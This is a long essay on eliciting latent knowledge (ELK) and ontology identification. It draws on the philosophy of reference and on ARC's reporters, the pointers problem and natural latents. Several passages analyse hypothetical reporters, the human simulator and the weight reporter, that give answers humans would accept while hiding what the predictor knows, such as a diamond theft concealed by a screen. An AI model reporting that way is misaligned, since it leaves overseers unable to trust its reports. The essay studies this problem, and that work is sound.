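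Quine concluded that translation manuals could fit everything that speakers are disposed to say and still conflict. Two translations of a sentence could even differ in truth value, as long as no evidence would prompt speakers to agree to the sentence or reject it. The three unlabelled states in the vault are a little like this. The translator and the weight reporter give the same answers wherever the trainers can label, and their answers differ only about a lump of lead that nobody can see.

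Noam Chomsky replied to Quine that translation is underdetermined by the evidence only in the way every scientific theory is, and that this doesn't show there is no fact about what a word means. Gareth Evans argued that the ways speakers combine words narrow the choice of translations. If speakers accept "white gavagai" only when the whole rabbit is white, a theory on which "gavagai" applies to rabbit parts needs a strange account of "white". A trainer also has evidence that Quine's linguist lacked, because the trainer can inspect the network as well as its outputs, so Quine's argument is strongest against training on behaviour alone.

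Hilary Putnam's argument in *Models and Reality* (1980) is harder to answer by collecting evidence. He considered an ideal theory that fits every possible observation and meets every other standard we have for theories. If such a theory is consistent, then by results in logic it has an interpretation that makes it true of the world, though perhaps not the one we intended. Putnam inferred that nothing in how we use a theory could single out the intended interpretation, and he used this against the view that even an ideal theory might be false.

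A simpler version, from Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), only reassigns names among the same objects. Suppose the vault contains a diamond, a key and a lamp. Let "the diamond" refer to the key, "the key" to the lamp and "the lamp" to the diamond. Then let "is on the pedestal" apply to the key exactly when the diamond is on the pedestal, to the lamp exactly when the key is, and to the diamond exactly when the lamp is. "The diamond is on the pedestal" is now about the key, but it is true in the same cases. If we change all the other predicates in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value.

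This version isn't a problem for ELK, because the owner wants to know whether to reject a plan, and a reporter that used the swapped interpretation throughout would give the same answers as the direct translator, even about plans that nobody understands. The weight reporter is dangerous because it changes the conditions under which a sentence is true, but only in cases that trainers can't label. Trainers can therefore leave open what each word refers to, as long as whole sentences are true in the right cases.

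In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis accepted that Putnam's argument works if the only requirement on an interpretation is that it make our theory true, but he denied that this is the only requirement. Putnam had already replied to proposals for further requirements, such as that words refer to what causes us to use them. He said they were just more theory, which someone could reinterpret along with the rest. Lewis answered that an interpretation has to meet the requirement itself, whether or not it makes the sentence stating that requirement true.

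The requirement he favoured is that words refer to relatively natural properties where possible. Being green is more natural than being grue, and having a certain mass or charge is more natural than either. The best interpretation balances how much of what we say it makes true against how natural it makes the referents. On this view "diamond" refers to diamonds rather than to whatever is a diamond in the open or a heavy object behind a screen, even if people have never labelled a case that distinguishes the two. (The conditions that define natural latents are one attempt to make this kind of naturalness precise.)

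Lewis's reply shows how the intended interpretation could be special without anyone having to describe it. But while he took naturalness to be a feature of the world that can fix reference even if nobody can measure it, a trainer needs to compute it. One measure Lewis suggested is the length of the shortest definition of a property in terms of perfectly natural properties, such as those of fundamental physics. In ELK, this resembles a penalty on the length of the translation map, except that the map starts from whatever variables the predictor uses.

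J. Robert G. Williams found a problem with this measure in *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (2007). If the world is complicated enough and our language simple enough, the intended referents of ordinary words may have such long definitions that a wrong interpretation with shorter definitions is better by Lewis's standard. Naturalness would then settle what our words refer to, but on the wrong referents. ARC's counterexample to complexity penalties has the same structure, with the correct map growing longer than the human simulator.

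Another possible requirement is that the causal relations match. *ELK Thought Dump* gives the example of a computer model of a hurricane, in which changing the air pressure at one point has roughly the same effects as it would in the real storm. Trainers could look for parts of the predictor that respond to changes as the corresponding parts of a human model do. The essay points out that this works for models that only simulate events forward in time, but not for those that also infer earlier events from later ones. If a predictor infers an earlier theft from an empty pedestal, the pedestal affects the theft within its computation.

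### The simulator among the wrong interpretations

The human simulator is one of many wrong interpretations, but unlike most of the others, some version of it will fit any labels that people can produce. Suppose an operator stages a theft with a lump of lead behind the screen and labels it correctly. In the example with three variables, this label rules out four of the eight maps, including the weight reporter and the simulator of a viewer. A simulator of the operator still fits. The weight reporter can't be adjusted in a similar way, because its rule is wrong about the lead.

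Almost all the bad reporters in ARC's replies to the prize proposals contain a human simulator, including the reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. This is weak evidence that simulators are central to the problem, because ARC usually began with a simulator and looked for the smallest change that would get it past the latest proposal. The pattern mostly reflects how ARC searched for counterexamples.

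Experiments don't yet provide more evidence for human simulators than for other wrong interpretations either. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* describes probes that worked in one domain and failed in another. These probes may have picked up some feature that happened to track truth in the first domain, much as weight tracks whether the diamond is present.

Reporters can also combine translation with simulation. In its reply to the proposals that compress the predictor's state, the Alignment Research Center expected that in practice the best compression would use something like direct translation in some places and something more like imitating people in others. If a predictor's knowledge has ten separate parts, and a reporter either translates or simulates each one, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible reporters. Ruling out the one that simulates every part leaves the direct translator and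 1,022 reporters that translate some parts and simulate others.

Trainers could try to exclude all of these by counting a reporter as a simulator if any of its answers depends on what people would believe instead of on what the predictor has inferred. But this definition would still miss the weight reporter, whose answers don't depend on anyone's beliefs. Trainers could broaden the definition again to cover every reporter that fits the labels and is wrong elsewhere. Excluding simulators in that sense would solve ontology identification, but only because "simulator" would then mean any wrong interpretation, and trainers would already have to know which interpretation is right to apply the definition.

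## How human concepts enter the definition of a right answer

People gave the word "diamond" its meaning, so the intended interpretation of "the diamond is on the pedestal" seems to depend on people before any training begins. ELK could depend on people in three ways that are easy to confuse. People may help determine which answers count as correct, and they may supply the training data. The machine may also have to represent people, or part of how they think, to answer.

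Each of these can occur without the others. A Celsius thermometer is correct if it reads 0 in melting ice, because people chose that scale, but it contains no representation of people. A model that forecasts a river's level may learn entirely from readings that people took by hand, but its forecast is right if the river reaches the predicted level. The human simulator represents people in great detail, although nobody's beliefs affect whether the diamond is on the pedestal.

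ELK, as ARC poses it, depends on people to label the training data. It is less obvious whether the definition of a right answer also depends on people and, if so, whether the machine would have to represent them.

### From human words to facts about people

Ontology identification is arguably about human concepts from the start. The owner asks questions in human words, and what those words mean depends on facts about people. A reporter is correct only if its answers are true given those meanings, so which reporter is correct also depends on facts about people.

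Any version of ELK worth solving must include questions in human words. The owner could instead ask about the predictor's own variables, such as whether variable 38 equals variable 187, and a reporter could read off the answer without translation. But the owner would not learn from the answer whether to reject the plan.

The premise about meaning is also true, but it applies to every question. If people had used "prime" for even numbers, the right answer to "Is 17 prime?" would have been "no". This doesn't make number theory about people, because human usage determines only which question someone is asking, and the answer then follows from arithmetic.

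The conclusion follows only for the standard of correctness, and only because people's usage determines which question is being asked. It does not follow that the trainers need human labels or that the reporter must contain a model of a person. The claim that nobody can define the direct translator without a model of human inference would also require the premise that what words refer to depends on how people reason.

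The main objection to the argument is that the correct answer doesn't depend on what people conclude. In the earlier numerical example, a year of burglaries changed what people concluded from a reassuring video, but the correct answer about the diamond stayed the same.

### Externalism about meaning

Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) supports this objection. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and seas has a different chemical formula, which he abbreviated as XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water". In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a speaker on Earth and his double on the other planet could have had the same thoughts and drawn the same conclusions from what they saw. Putnam held that the word "water" still referred to a different liquid on each planet. Philosophers call this view externalism,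 because it holds that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head.

Another of Putnam's examples is more like the vault case. Some metals that aren't gold might have passed every test Archimedes knew. Putnam argued that Archimedes would have been wrong to call them gold, because his word for gold applied to whatever shared the hidden structure of ordinary gold. An honest reporter working for Archimedes would have told him that these metals weren't gold, even if every Greek with the same evidence would have called them gold.

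The person asking a question doesn't even need to be good at recognising what they're asking about. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his words "elm" and "beech" still referred to different trees because other speakers could tell them apart. A reporter that modelled how Putnam identified trees would learn very little about what he meant by "elm".

One reply is that hidden structure alone doesn't determine what a word refers to. Putnam's own example is jade. People use the word for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different chemical compositions but similar textures. They could have reserved it for one and treated the other as an imitation, as they do with gold and fool's gold, without any change in the minerals. What the word refers to therefore also depends on how people use it and what they are disposed to say when they learn that two samples have different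 structures. So under externalism, the standard of correctness still depends partly on facts about people.

Relying on these dispositions also brings some facts about inference back into the definition. People are disposed to say "diamond" when they see a real diamond or the thief's recording of one. If the word referred to whatever makes people say it, "diamond" would mean "diamond or convincing recording", and nobody would ever be mistaken in using it. Jerry Fodor discussed this in the 1980s as the disjunction problem. He answered that the mistaken uses depend on the correct ones. People wouldn't call the recording a diamond if they didn't use the word for diamonds, but they would still use it for diamonds if no recording had ever fooled them.

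Applying Fodor's test requires knowing what people would say in altered circumstances, which depends partly on how they get from evidence to belief. But it requires much less of this knowledge than the human simulator does. One needs to know only enough to tell the uses of a word that people would stand by from those they would withdraw if they found out about the screen, not how likely people think theft is or which software vulnerabilities they forget to check.

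### When a model counts as knowing

Christiano and colleagues use informal signs to judge whether a model knew a better answer than the one it gave, and some of these signs refer to people.

The question must be about something in the world, and it must be straightforward to interpret both in the case at hand and in the relevant training examples. The two answers must be very different. The thing in question must have observable effects that people roughly understand, although causes they don't understand may also affect what they observe. These conditions ensure that people's words pick out one thing clearly enough for an answer to be wrong.

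Besides the robust correlation already described, there are two other signs that the predictor knows about something: the best forecast depends on that thing, and the correlated feature improves the particular forecast at issue. Suppose the recording on the thief's screen lasts 40 seconds and repeats with a faint jump. A predictor that forecasts the jump does well because the screen is there, and would do worse if the camera were showing a real diamond. If the reporter then says there is no screen, it is hard to deny that the model knew there was one.

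The remaining sign is that the AI understands everything relevant about how people use language. It can predict what people would say about the concepts involved, including in hypothetical cases and in discussions of how the thing being described would affect what they observe. It would also answer correctly wherever people can judge correctly, if that lowered its loss. This condition concerns what the AI represents, and it excludes models that don't understand the words, because a model that has never learned what "diamond" means can't be said to know that the sentence "the diamond is safe" is false.

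Not every honest reporter needs a model of human speech. Christiano and colleagues say that their signs of knowledge aren't necessary for it and make a strong case only when they occur together. In the Game of Life example, the translator uses a table of cell patterns and nothing about how people talk. A breaker who wants an undeniable counterexample will choose a predictor that does understand language, but a translator for that predictor needn't use that part of it.

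Christiano and colleagues don't expect to have a formal definition of knowledge until someone solves the problem. Until then, they rely on human judgement to decide whether a model knew better. Human judgement enters the standard in another way here, because people are judging the training method rather than the reporter's answers.

### Four hard cases

ARC restricts its problem to narrow elicitation, where the questions must already make sense to the person asking and the right answer must be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening in the world. The reporter doesn't have to explain new concepts, and important events may occur that people have no way of asking about.

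ARC mainly wants to know why things look normal. Suppose a camera shows people leading healthy, happy lives. The ordinary explanation is that they are well and the camera works. But the camera could be pointing at a moving picture, the people could be actors or automata, or tiny computers could be controlling some of their neurons. In these cases, the scene looks normal only because somebody worked to make it look that way. The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from all the others, but it doesn't have to say which of the others is true.

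Which explanation counts as ordinary depends on people's model of the world. To see how much this matters, one can keep the physical events the same, change that model, and check whether the right answer changes. Christiano and colleagues discuss four cases that give different results.

Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7" because tiny machines have altered the electrical field in one of his neurons. A reporter may explain his choice as randomness, since people have no better explanation for such choices. Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". People can explain this answer by saying that Bob learned it and is inclined to give it honestly. But if someone has hollowed out that part of his brain and a machine there produces the word, it is unambiguously wrong to say that he answered "Paris" because he learned it in school.

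Machines cause Bob's answer in both cases, so the difference lies in what people can explain. If people understood how brains normally pick random numbers, "randomness" would be wrong too, so the right answer here depends on the human explanatory model.

Human concepts decide less in the case of the replaced chair. Christiano and colleagues add a version in which somebody replaces the chair one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06. It is then ambiguous whether it is still the same chair, as with the ship of Theseus, whose planks people replace over many years. But it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. People contribute the idea that a chair stays as it is unless something acts on it, but whether something acted on this chair depends on what happened in the room.

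The miasma case depends most on the human model. Suppose people believe that flu comes from miasma, a kind of bad air, while the AI knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only explanation people have for so many illnesses at once. Christiano and colleagues would like the reporter to say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people use "miasma" to explain. If a terrorist had instead looked up the guest list and poisoned everyone, the reporter should not blame miasma, even though people might.

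One could instead translate "miasma" by people's description of it. The answer after the party would then be "no", because no bad air of the kind they imagine caused the flu. The choice between the translations doesn't depend on facts about viruses, but on whether people use the word mainly for a kind of air or for whatever makes guests fall ill together. It matters in practice, because someone who hears "yes" may burn the rubbish outside the house, which does nothing to stop a virus. Christiano and colleagues would not accept this case as a counterexample to a proposed method, because people's model of miasma is too poor for statements about it to be unambiguous.

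In the last case, an AI has to create a strawberry on a plate from scratch. It isn't clear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, but the reporter doesn't need to settle this, because the owner can ask where the object came from. People ordinarily explain a strawberry by saying that someone picked it from a plant that grew from the seed of another strawberry plant. If the AI assembled the object by methods nobody understands, the reporter can answer that something beyond people's understanding happened, but it can't give the ordinary explanation.

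The AI may also have made the plant. The owner can then ask where the plant came from, and keep tracing its origin back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The right answer depends on what actually happened, although the human model determines which history the owner asks about.

In all four cases, the right answer depends on the human explanatory model, meaning the things people believe exist and what they think causes what, rather than on the conclusions they would draw from the evidence. The poisoned party shows this most clearly. People would infer miasma, but the right answer is still "no" because their own idea of miasma doesn't include a man poisoning guests.

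The translation map therefore depends on part of what a human simulator contains. In ARC's Bayes nets, a person's belief comes from the net, the observations and the person's method of inference. The hard cases use the net's variables and the arrows between them, but not the person's limited view or errors in inference.

If people's explanations define the right answer, the reporter may describe anything people can't explain as chance. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advert, chosen by a brilliant marketer, that causes a viewer to devote himself to making paperclips five years later. Narrow elicitation wouldn't flag the advert. They tentatively suggest comparing the viewer with versions of himself who watched other adverts that seemed just as harmless to him. If nearly all of them care little about paperclips, the AI shouldn't treat the one exception's devotion as his considered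 view, even though nobody understands how the advert worked.

### Ontology identification before ELK

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) is the first account of ontology identification that Christiano and colleagues know of. It concerns an agent that replaces its model of the world and has to carry its goals over to the new one. De Blanc proposed doing this with bisimulation, which pairs the states of the two models so that the same action has matching effects in both. For example, an agent that wanted to reach the end of a corridor would look in its new model for states that respond to its movements as the end of the corridor did in the old one. Christiano and colleagues think this method would fail on counterexamples like those to their regularizers.

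Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, posed the problem of specifying an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given unlimited computing power. He chose diamond because it has a fairly exact physical definition. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four others. The programmers may still not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of, or how the agent's model represents them.

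Suppose programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei build an agent to make diamonds, which it identifies by counting carbon atoms bound to four others. The agent considers only universes made of indivisible atoms, but experiments soon give results that no simple universe of this kind would produce. Its simplest remaining hypothesis is that a giant computer in a universe of indivisible atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside the computer. It is missing a step that Arbital calls utility rebinding, in which it would redefine carbon as nuclei with six protons.

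The diamond example suggests that ontology identification isn't entirely about human concepts. The definition of diamond refers to atoms and bonds, and the agent needs no human labels, but it still can't find diamonds in its new model. Matching two models can therefore be hard even when the standard of correctness contains almost nothing specific to people.

Human judgment still matters at the edges of the category. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this with whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. Someone could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still not know how much to care about the chimpanzee. Christiano and colleagues, comparing their work with earlier research, acknowledge that ARC avoids such cases by restricting itself to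 narrow elicitation. Philosophers have also studied the earlier problem, ontology identification. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, related it to reduction and to whether two theories can lack any common terms.

A commenter on Arbital's page objects that the difficulty comes from writing the definition into a fixed model. An agent that had learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could use the same method under its new physics, and would probably update its beliefs about the referent along with its others. This seems right if the agent has learned what the word refers to, but it may instead have learned only when people say the word.

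### The pointers problem

John Wentworth generalised the dependence on human models in *The Pointers Problem*. He represents a person as an agent with a causal model of the world, who chooses actions to maximise the expected value of a utility function u(X), where X is the set of variables in that model. Most of these variables are latent. People care about trees, cars and other people, which they infer from what they see and hear.

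People also care about the actual values of these variables. Someone might pay to have their name engraved on a plaque and sent out of the solar system. They would not want the engraver to leave the name off, even if they would never find out. They want their name to be on the plaque, so an AI that only made them believe it was there would not have given them what they paid for.

An AI can make this mistake without intending to deceive. Suppose it shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if they notice pictures of mass graves in its news reports, but they miss killings that nobody reported. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news.

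The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to a person's latent variables, and to define "corresponds". Sometimes nothing corresponds to them. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but ghosts may not exist. Wentworth therefore considers it a type error to speak of values as satisfied outside the model that defines them. An AI that adopts the human model will also adopt its mistakes, while one that uses a better model may find that it contains nothing the person's values apply to.

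Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, argued in the comments that what to do in such cases also depends on what people want. People have often found out that something they valued didn't exist, and they have views about how to respond. He wanted an AI to use the prior beliefs that people would endorse on reflection, rather than those inferred from their behaviour. Wentworth agreed that cases like the ghosts need something like this, but he thought a general method could probably find most correspondences and return an error where there were none.

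For narrow elicitation, it is often good enough for the AI to report an error when it can't find what a question refers to. If the AI can find the diamond in the vault and reports that it can't find the ghosts, it has answered every question that had an unambiguous answer. The vault's owner doesn't need it to decide what would be best for ghosts. Demski's argument matters more for an AI that acts on people's values than for one that reports facts to them.

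In another exchange in the comments on *The Pointers Problem*, one commenter expected advanced AI to understand English so well that people could identify their concepts by naming them. A second commenter replied that "the AI understands what I mean" could be true in two senses. The words might refer to the same things in the AI's model as in the person's, or the AI might be very good at predicting, and causing, behaviour that depends on the words. The second commenter saw no argument yet that an AI which understands words in the predictive sense must also use them to refer to the right things.

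A human simulator can understand "diamond" perfectly in the predictive sense. ARC's sign of linguistic understanding also requires the AI to predict what people would say, but it is more demanding because it includes hypothetical cases. An AI that can predict how people would react to being told about the screen has enough information to work out that they don't use "diamond" for recordings. This could help a trainer define the right answer, but it gives the reporter no reason to use that information when it answers.

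### What a finite set of labels can fix

Another argument is that human labels can't contain enough information about human concepts to train a safe reporter. Suppose an algorithm takes a predictor and a finite set of correct yes-or-no labels from cases that people can judge. Suppose it returns a reporter that never says "yes" when the truth is "no" and correctly says "yes" in at least one case that people can't judge.

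The trainers can add the newly answered cases to their labels, train another predictor and run the algorithm again. A combined reporter that answers "yes" whenever any individual reporter does is also safe, since none of them gives a false "yes". If the trainers can always find a predictor that computes something useful for the next step, the process can't stop until the combined reporter answers every case correctly.

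This would be surprising, because people revise their concepts for a purpose when they meet unfamiliar cases. The organisers of a paragliding event, for instance, had to distinguish licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a licence that counted locally. The organisers could have extended their categories in several reasonable ways, and they chose based on what the categories were for. A reporter that was right about every case would need information about such purposes, but the labels covered only factual questions. The conclusion is that no algorithm can give both guarantees from a finite, narrow set of labels. The argument isn't a proof, since it derives no contradiction and doesn't show that the process ever finishes.

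One objection is that the steps might keep adding new cases without ever covering all of them. Suppose the question is whether an essay is about astrology, and people have labelled only essays of up to 100,000 characters. A reporter could handle a slightly longer essay that ends in a blank space by deleting the space and judging the rest. It could then handle essays ending in two blanks, then three, and so on. Each step would add new cases, but the reporter would never learn to judge an essay with 100,001 characters of text.

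The safety guarantee is also very strong. If each step has a 99% chance of adding no false "yes", independently of the others, the chance that a hundred steps add none is only about 37%. Repetition also cannot create information, because no procedure can learn more from the labels than a single ideal Bayesian update would. A defender can reply that the steps might be a slow way of carrying out that update. The dispute is then about how much the original labels and the learner's prior beliefs together imply.

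The most important objection for ELK is that the argument changes the set of cases partway through. It begins with cases where the question has an objective answer, but the question's meaning is still open in the example of the pilot without a local licence. Narrow elicitation leaves out cases like the pilot's. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" when someone has taken the diamond apart and reassembled it, and a planner could still find plans under which the diamond is clearly safe.

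Defenders of the argument reply that knowing when to stop also requires knowing what people care about. If a plan turned the diamond into its exact mirror image, the result would still be a diamond, and the owner wouldn't mind. But if a surgical robot did the same to a pet dog, the dog would starve even though every organ looked healthy, because its reversed molecules could not digest any food on Earth. Moving or rotating the dog is harmless, and labels from ordinary cases give no evidence that reflecting it is different.

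The owner could avoid this disaster by asking whether the dog will be able to eat, which has an unambiguous answer. But people who knew nothing about mirror-image molecules would have no reason to ask. The example therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the argument's: labels from familiar cases may not reveal which unfamiliar changes matter. Safe answers to narrow questions may still be possible.

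The same gap exists in research on learning human values from behaviour. People care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. The paper treats the things people value as outcomes, and defines an outcome as a set of fully specified possible worlds, such as all those in which the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. An AI whose model describes the world as fields would first have to work out which of its states belong to that set.

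When the labels fit more than one rule, a learner needs something else to choose between them. If the unlicensed pilots in a training set all happen to be inexperienced and named John, Sarah or Kelly, the labels fit a rule about names as well as a rule about licences. People would ignore the names because a licence seems a more natural basis for a category. A learner with the same preference could choose the rule about licences over the rule about names without being told anything about the organisers. It would still need more information to decide about the experienced pilot, because experience is as natural a basis as a licence, and the choice between them depends on what the organisers want the category for.

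## Whether concepts shared by all good models could replace a human model

If anything that models the world well ends up with a variable for diamonds, trainers could specify the translation map by conditions on the world and the two models, without knowing how people get from evidence to belief. The preference for sorting pilots by licence rather than by name would also need no information about people, because the world would make some categories better than others. This is the most direct way to define the direct translator without human psychology, but it works only if such variables exist and include the things people ask about.

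### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis, from Wentworth's *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), makes two claims. The first is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system. A kettle of water contains a huge number of molecules, but someone across the room needs to know little more than the water's volume and temperature. The second claim is that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same summaries. Wentworth adds that these are the concepts people already use and care about.

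The second claim could fail even if the first is true. A comment on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* distinguishes the view that natural abstractions are useful from the view that they are unique. Competing schools within one science suggest that several sets of concepts can be useful for the same subject. The commenter is still optimistic, because an AI might collect enough useful abstractions that ours are among them. But trainers would still face their original problem of picking out the human ones.

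*Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of this research, separates the hypothesis about what minds learn from a mathematical proposal about what natural abstractions are. The proposal defines them as information that many parts of the world carry redundantly. The separation matters here because the mathematics can be correct even if no real network learns human concepts. The review also criticises the research programme's progress and its relevance to alignment.

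### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the clearest version of the mathematics so far. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂. Alice explains the observables with a latent variable Λ_A and Bob with Λ_B, and the two latents may be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's.

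A latent Λ is natural over the two observables if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, requires the observables to be independent given the latent:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The second, redundancy, requires each observable to determine the latent by itself, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. With two observables, this means one can drop either and still recover the latent. With more than two, redundancy is stricter than being able to drop any one, because each observable must be enough alone.

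The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly meets both conditions. You can work out the temperature from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk from those in a distant chunk. Many variables meet only one condition. For example, two parents' genes help to explain why their daughters have similar heights, but nobody can recover the genes from one daughter's height. Some observables have no natural latent.

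Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits how far a variable is from being one. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The redundancy error is the conditional entropy H(Λ | Xᵢ), the average uncertainty about the latent Λ that remains after seeing one observable Xᵢ. The mediation error measures how much the observables still depend on each other once the latent is known.

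Their main theorem concerns two latents over the same observables. If Λ meets the mediation condition with error ε_med and Λ′ meets the redundancy condition with error ε_red, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

When both errors are zero, Λ determines Λ′. If knowing Λ left some doubt about Λ′, each observable would settle that doubt. The observables would then still carry information about each other given Λ, which mediation rules out. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the same theorem algebraically, without the diagrams that Wentworth and Lorell use.

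In the worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (which tells her whether most flips were heads), and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same median.

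The medians are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That range contains about 6% of the prior probability, and within it Carol has roughly one bit of uncertainty about the first median after seeing the second batch. Her average uncertainty should therefore be about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

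The median is not a natural latent. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second probably has about 900 too, and knowing only that both had a majority of heads doesn't explain this. By a rough calculation, the batches still share about 3 bits of information once Carol knows the median. The exact bias would explain the similarity, but no finite number of flips reveals all its decimal places. Carol could round it, but coarse rounding leaves the batches dependent and fine rounding makes the value harder to recover. Wentworth and Lorell call the bias of a die an approximate natural latent because each half of 1,000 rolls gives about the same estimate. That is a reasonable intuition, but it leaves out this trade-off.

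### When a translation must exist

The translation theorem follows from the main one. Suppose that Alice and Bob agree about the observables and that each has a latent that mediates between those observables. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent determines it because his mediates.

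For the other direction, suppose Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent. This is allowed because once X₁ is known, X₂ gives no further information about it. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ alone determines Alice's latent. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too. The redundancy condition is this requirement that X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent on their own.

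In ELK, Alice is the person and Bob is the predictor. A comment on *Natural Latents* points out that the person's variable only needs to be redundant, provided the predictor's latents mediate. If either observable alone determines the answer to the person's question to within 0.05 bits, and the predictor's latents leave only 0.01 bits of dependence between the observables, then those latents determine the answer to within 0.11 bits. A translation map then exists for that variable, even if the predictor describes the world using fields and has nothing called "diamond".

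The theorem improves on ARC's intuition that a translation map should exist by giving conditions under which the map must exist and a limit on its error. But it doesn't limit the map's length or how long the map takes to compute, so a complexity penalty could still favour the human simulator. It also doesn't provide a way to find the map. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

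Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, which might help with the search. Trainers could choose observables that reveal whether there is a diamond and look for the predictor's natural latent over them. The result would be correct only up to a relabelling of its values, because the conditions for a natural latent don't determine which value means "present". A few labelled cases would settle which value is which, far fewer than a reporter would need to learn the concept from labels alone.

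### Agreement and average error

The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is harder to satisfy in the vault example. In the case of the thief's recording, the predictor gives the diamond a 5% chance of being there and the owner gives it 99.99%, so they disagree about what someone would find on opening the vault. The comment on *Natural Latents* suggests starting from a point where the person and the AI agree, then letting the AI learn more and reading the person's variable off the AI's latents. But the theorem allows for approximation only in the other two conditions, so its guarantee doesn't apply as stated if the agents agree only approximately about the observables.

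The error terms are also averages, but ELK is concerned with exceptional cases. In the three-variable Bayes net for the vault, a viewer has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the diamond before looking at the camera's picture and about 0.045 bits on average afterward, which is less than in Carol's example. So by this measure, the camera nearly determines whether the diamond is there.

All the remaining error comes from cases where the camera shows a diamond, and the viewer is wrong exactly when there is a screen and no diamond. Such cases are rare under the original probabilities, but the planner may often find plans that lead to them. A translation that is accurate to within a tenth of a bit on average can therefore be wrong every time the owner needs it. To rule this out, trainers would need a bound that holds for the plans the planner selects, but the same variable may no longer be close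 to natural under those plans.

"Diamond" fits the theorem's conditions well with better observables, such as a scratch test and a measurement of how the stone conducts heat. Each reveals whether the stone is a diamond, and once you know that it is, one result tells you little about the other. Any predictor that explains both results must therefore carry information about whether the stone is a diamond. But the owner's *belief* that the diamond is there fits the conditions equally well with different observables. What the owner tells the insurer and whether the owner calls the police each reveal the belief, and they are roughly independent given it, so a predictor that explains both must carry information about the belief too. The theorem guarantees a translation for each variable but gives no reason to prefer one. To get the right one, the trainer has to know that "diamond" is about scratch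 tests rather than calls to the police. This requires some knowledge of what people mean by the word, though not of how they weigh evidence.

### Sameness of concepts under transformations

Another way to match concepts is by how they change. Suppose a person and a machine watch the same world over the same time steps. The person uses a function Eval_H to update a state s_H with each new observation, and the machine uses Eval_M to update its state s_M. The trainers want a map F from machine states to human states.

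Within a single mind, one could call two concepts the same if every transformation gives the same result for both. This definition doesn't work across minds, because no transformation takes both human and machine concepts as inputs. One can still require that corresponding states remain in correspondence after the same event:

F(Eval_M(s_M, o_M)) = Eval_H(F(s_M), o_H)

Here o_M and o_H are the machine's and the person's observations of the event. Training would make the two sides as close as possible. This is like matching two unlabelled diagrams of dots and arrows, where the pattern of arrows can show which dots correspond. The Game of Life would be a natural test. The person could see whether most cells are alive in each 5 by 5 square, and the machine could see the same for each 3 by 3 square. If F worked, it would give the person beliefs that led to better forecasts.

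However, this definition takes the human state space and Eval_H as given. Real people can't supply Eval_H, since nobody can read a complete description of their own mental state and report what the next one would be. Trainers would have to train a model of a person to supply it. The right-hand side of the equation would then contain a model of human inference, which the method was supposed to avoid.

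The equation also seems to favour the wrong reporter, the human simulator. If F is the human simulator and Eval_H describes how the person actually updates, the two sides are always equal. Now suppose F is the direct translator, and the machine sees the thief take the diamond while the person sees only the recording. The left-hand side is then the belief that the diamond is gone. On the right-hand side, the person starts out believing the diamond is there, sees a diamond on camera and still believes it is there. The two sides differ, so training penalises the direct translator for reporting the theft.

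### Whether trained networks converge

Neither approach shows which variables real networks learn. In 2024, Huh and colleagues hypothesized that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

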